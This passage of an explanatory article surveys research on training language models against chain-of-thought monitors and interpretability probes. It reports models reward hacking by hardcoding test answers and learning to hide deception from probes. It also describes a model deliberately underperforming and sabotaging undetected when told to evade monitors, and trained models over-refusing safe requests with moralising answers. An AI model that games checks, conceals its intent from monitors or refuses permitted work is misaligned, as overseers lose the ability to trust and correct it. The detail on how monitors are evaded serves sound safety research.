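| Cheats and keeps quiet | 1 | 1 |
| Tries honestly | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Cheating is the best strategy under both the penalty and the bonus, but the model does better to hide it under the penalty and admit it under the bonus. The bonus therefore lets developers find the problem and fix the task's reward.

The bonus for accurate reports depends on somebody knowing whether a report is accurate. Researchers can easily check reports about planted cues by removing the cue and running the model again, but for most of what influences a capable model, nobody has a list of things to remove. The incentive to report honestly also reverses if developers start to punish what the model discloses, which is why Turpin and colleagues warn against training on the admissions. Goodhart's law still applies, because the bonus rewards reports that the judge accepts as accurate, whether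 or not they are.

### What laboratories do with reasoning text

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives the case for not training against what a model writes in its chain of thought. If training never penalises this text, it creates no incentive for the model to hide anything in it. Training also favours thoughts that help the model reach a good answer, so the text should contain information about how the model reached it. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. It has also promised to report in its system cards how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from chains of thought, for as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

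CST and verbalization fine-tuning both train the model on its reasoning text, so they are hard to reconcile with this policy. Confessions fit it better because the training pressure applies to a separate output, which leaves the chain of thought available as a held-out check on whether the confession is true.

Laboratories haven't always followed the policy. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some recent models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects harder to measure, and it kept the policy. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought to grading in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models, including Claude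 Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second such incident at the company. It argues that the mistake significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) calls preserving the monitorability of chains of thought a core goal of OpenAI's research programme, but reports that monitorability has fallen. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and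 Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. Anthropic reports a related problem in Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes reasons about being graded without writing it down. OpenAI concludes from the Astra results that auditors need techniques that don't rely on the chain of thought.

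## Probes used as a training reward

A probe reads activations, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes in its chain of thought. Researchers mostly use probes to monitor finished models, but computing a probe's score takes little time or compute, which also makes it attractive as a reward during training. The model might then learn to behave better, or it might only learn to score well on the probe, in which case the developer could also no longer rely on the probe for monitoring.

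### Grading a model's corrections

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to provide the reward when training Google's open model Gemma-3-12B to produce fewer *hallucinations*, the false claims that language models make up. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answer, but checking a claim about a historical figure takes a web search. The researchers estimate that 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the fact-checker would have cost about $344,000. With probes, the rewards cost about $3,800.

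They used the expensive method only to make labels. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers, and Gemini extracted some five million claims and looked them up, finding 23% of them unsupported. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to repair false claims. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate these judgements. Training works like this:

1. Gemma answers a question.
2. One probe finds the factual claims in the answer.
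3. Another estimates whether each claim is false.
4. If a claim looks false, Gemma gets it back in a separate conversation, decides whether to keep, correct or retract it, and writes a short addition to the answer.
5. A third probe grades corrections, and a fourth grades retractions.

The reward is

probe's grade × legibility × relevance,

where the original Gemma judges legibility and relevance by reading the text. Because the three numbers multiply, a correction that the probe grades at 0.9 earns at most 0.09 if its legibility is 0.1.

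### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, the researchers feed the learning model's text to a *frozen copy* with Gemma's original weights, and the grading probes read the copy's activations instead of the learning model's. The learning model can raise its score by writing a better correction, or by writing text that produces high-scoring activations in the copy without being a better correction. Changing how it represents the same text internally does not affect its score.

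Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later Goodfire paper, explain the difference with a formula. If ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the model's weights, then

∇(average score) = average of [score × ∇ log p(text) + ∇ score].

The first term changes which texts the model is likely to write. The second changes the score of a text it has already written, by changing the activations. This gives a developer three options:

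| Probe reads | Score enters training as | Effect on the model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy | A reward | Changing them earns nothing |
| The model being trained | A reward | Training ignores the second term, but activations still shift as the weights change |
| The model being trained | Part of the loss, with gradients through the probe | Training changes them directly to improve the score |

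### Where the 58% comes from

On 999 test prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The reduction has three parts, each measured as a share of the original number:

| Source | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10% |
| Corrections inserted while it writes lead to fewer false claims later in the answer | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual false claims | 12.5% |

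The trained model achieves only the 10% reduction on its own. The rest requires running the probes alongside it, and the full figure also requires the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes can choose the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, Gemma without the reinforcement learning achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the benefit didn't require that training.

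The 10% drop in first-draft errors is still interesting because the reward graded only the repairs. The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so the drop didn't come from claiming less. It also scored about the same on most standard benchmarks, though its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. The model then fixed 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Out of every 100 false claims, about 12 were fixed, 20 were properly retracted and 68 were neither. Gemini judged these results using much the same procedure that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes could have learned the error and the evaluation would not reveal it. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce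 this risk.

### Whether the probes survived

After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The choices were about as good as when the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post on the same work, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing representations, but calls the result "only a first data point".

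This is a modest test. The frozen copy removed the reward for changing representations, so the probes' continued success is only weak evidence about set-ups that do reward such changes. The task also involved mistakes such as wrong dates, which gave the model nothing to hide, and a probe that ranks corrections well might still miss a deliberate lie. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that with more optimisation, evading the probes might become easier than learning the behaviour. They tested only their own probes, so the results don't show whether other interpretability tools would still work.

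### Training against a deception detector

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, studies models trained to write code in a setting where they can get the reward by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A probe trained to detect deception penalises them for doing this. The researchers found that training against the probe can teach a model to conceal its deception rather than to be honest.

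Some conditions did produce honest models. The detector's penalty had to be large enough, and so did a second penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, known as *KL regularisation*. The second penalty is small when the original model would have been about as likely to write the same text, and large when it would hardly ever have written it. This example with invented numbers suggests why a developer might need both:

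| Strategy | Task reward | Detector penalty | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Open cheating | 1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

Honesty receives the highest reward here. Concealed cheating would receive 0.9 without the KL penalty, as would open cheating without the detector. According to the conference abstract, strong KL and detector penalties "reliably" produce honesty, while FAR.AI's page for *The Obfuscation Atlas* claims only that they can produce it.

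The probe also became less reliable when nobody trained against it. The models' activations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without the penalty, so deceptive text could stop triggering the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't cause this drift, because a reward only makes some texts more likely than others, as in the first term of the formula above. If they are right, a developer who keeps a probe out of training can't assume it still works at the end.

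Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) disagree about the cause in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on a similar coding task, using a probe to read the model during training. To measure drift, they gave the same text to the trained model and the original and compared the probe's scores. When they penalised flagged answers, the trained model's activations scored lower on average. When they discarded flagged answers instead, this drift did not occur, although some models still learned to cheat. This suggests that the penalty caused the drift, at least in their set-up. Fel and colleagues also found that a harmfulness probe kept its accuracy when they trained without a penalty, so the decay in *The Obfuscation Atlas* isn't inevitable.

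Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how useful it will be in training. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, and made their errors at random, worked at least as well as real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn and exploit, unlike the errors of a real monitor.

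Another of their tasks suggests that the success of *Features as Rewards* may be less general. The model wrote biographies and received more reward for adding facts, even when this made the biographies less accurate. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training. The best version of the method reduced hallucination only slightly, while a strong language-model judge suppressed it fully. The comparison with *Features as Rewards* is indirect, because this probe was trained on different data and applied to a much smaller model, and the reward here favoured hallucination.

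### The case for keeping interpretability out of training

Many safety researchers want to reserve interpretability for testing because, as in the French-speaker example, a test loses much of its value once training can search for ways to pass it. A commenter on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) adds that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, one obvious possibility is that the activations no longer reveal it, and the developer has nothing left to check.

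Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, answers that all training applies pressure to some proxy for what we want. Developers already do this with behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle why they shouldn't also do it with activations. Training on activations may also let developers specify things they can't specify through behaviour, such as whether the model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it knew someone was watching.

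He also doubts that there is a working test to protect. In February 2026 he didn't trust any existing lie detector and considered the use of interpretability in system cards experimental. Interpretability also includes many tools, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work.

The best rejoinder comes from the same commenter, who expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches concealment. If a probe appears to stop reward hacking and nobody has a second detector they trust, the company will probably ship the model. Nanda replies that outsiders could easily research whether a technique teaches concealment, and that this research should be a priority. But he adds that critics should also show either that the technique fails at its job or that the tool it breaks was useful, which would be harder. I think this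 puts too much of the burden of proof on critics, because a tool may only become useful later, when models are better at hiding things.

Nanda does worry about repeatedly refitting the probe during training. A model trained against a fixed probe might evade that probe but leave the information where a new one can find it. Constant refitting blocks each such evasion, so it should change behaviour more effectively, but he expects it to eventually produce a model that probes can't read. Another commenter asks why the risk should grow, since a developer whose last refit worked seems to face the same gamble as before. Nanda answers that each round adds pressure against the model being readable at all.

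### Goodfire's case for intentional design

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath, sets out a more ambitious plan. Developers currently train a model, test it and adjust the data, with little idea of what the model learns from each example. McGrath wants developers to be able to see what the model is about to learn from an example and choose which parts to keep.

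In his illustration, the training text solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate, so the model would learn both arithmetic and pirate talk. Each pattern in a sparse autoencoder has a vector and an activation, and an estimate of how much the example would affect that pattern is

activation × (pattern's vector · gradient),

averaged over the tokens, where the gradient is the change that training is asking for. A developer could then reject the changes labelled as pirate talk. Simply deleting them from the gradient doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn what the data rewards. McGrath therefore wants methods that don't "fight" gradient descent, and gives the frozen copy as an example. Nanda makes a similar point. If there is another way to do well on the task, an intervention only has to be harder to break than that alternative is to learn.

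Fel and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a demonstration. They trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the bird. An ordinary model could get every training image right from the background alone. They found the direction in the activations that distinguishes land from water, and added a penalty to the loss:

(rate at which the answer changes along that direction)².

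This is a new form of faithfulness by construction, because the training is meant to make "the background didn't affect the answer" a true explanation. The held-out test used birds on the wrong backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest group was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with various versions of the penalty. But when the researchers kept the penalised direction fixed, the model moved the background information to a different direction, so they had to find the direction again every 100 steps, the kind of refitting that worries Nanda.

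McGrath proposes to solve the held-out problem by training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools have to be fast, but a developer can use much slower ones for a single test before release. He admits that the idea is untested and that the tools may share assumptions, so training against one could weaken the others. A simpler objection to choosing what a model learns is that the developer can only reject changes that the labels describe correctly, and training can still put unwanted behaviour into the parts that nobody understands.

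### What happened when researchers tried it

Nanda's post listed questions that experiments could answer, and two papers from the second half of 2026 address several of them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, September 2026) trained models with gradients passing through the probe, the most direct of the three options, and compared frozen probes with continuously updated ones. A frozen probe here is one that stays the same while it reads the changing model, not one that reads a frozen copy of the model.

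The frozen probes' measure of harmfulness fell to zero, but the models still gave many harmful answers. Updated probes did change behaviour. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, they raised the score of the open model Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and its answers stayed coherent.

In the harmfulness experiments, the models almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others produced broken text. Training with the probes as a reward had taught the models what to avoid but not how to give a good answer.

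Libon and colleagues then trained new linear probes on the finished models. The new probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as probes on the original models, so refitting hadn't done the damage Nanda feared. This is good evidence against the claim that any training on a probe makes a model unreadable, but it doesn't show what happens under much longer or stronger training, where Nanda expects the problem.

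Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and tested whether the *old* probe still worked. Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training | Original probe | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No harmfulness penalty | 0.87 | Not needed |
| Probe score used as a reward | 0.84–0.86 | Not needed |
| Gradients through the probe | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

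So the claim "without losing monitorability" holds only if the overseer trains a new probe. After a longer training run with gradients, the original probe scored 0.30 on one model. It usually rated harmful answers as safer than safe ones, so an overseer who kept using it would have been better off with no probe.

A second experiment showed the same pattern. A model had to solve a number puzzle without opening a file that contained the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised cheating from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every reward or penalty based on the probe nearly eliminated cheating, and the models then solved almost all the puzzles honestly. The original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients passed through it, but only to 0.87–0.90 when they did not. A new probe reached at least 0.97 in every case.

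These results support Goodfire's choice to keep gradients away from the probe. Using a frozen copy reduced harmful answers more than Libon's method did, but the models refused 14–20% of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 2–10% with Libon's. With further training, answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals. The probe still worked as a monitor, but these answers scored as harmless without being useful.

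### Which measures can stay held out

Once a developer has trained on a probe, the question is which other tests can still provide independent evidence. The experiments give partial answers:

| Later test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The same probe | Nearly as good if training used it only as a reward in Fel and colleagues' experiments; unreliable if gradients passed through it |
| The original probes at other layers | Also lost accuracy after training with gradients, from about the sixth layer onwards |
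| A new linear probe | Usually worked, but failed at one layer of the bird model after researchers erased everything a linear probe could read |
| A new nonlinear probe | Recovered the information at that layer; under some penalties, found nothing at the last layer |
| Another language model that reads the output | Compromised when training used a judge of the same kind |
| Activation oracles and automated interpretability agents | McGrath's suggestion for the test set, still hypothetical |
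| A direct check of behaviour, such as whether the model opened the file | Unaffected by changes in activations, but only for behaviour that somebody can check |

Wong and colleagues found that when a model learned to evade the language-model judge it was training against, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 points. Better judges or prompts might have prevented these drops, but keeping a monitor out of training isn't enough if it makes the same mistakes as the one used in training.

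New probes have a different weakness because they need labelled examples. These are easy to supply for harmful answers or forbidden files. But when a model is successfully hiding a motive, nobody knows which examples to label, and the overseer may have only an old probe. Blind audits offer a way to study this case, since the team that planted the objective has the labels and can see how training against a probe affects the auditors' chances of finding it.
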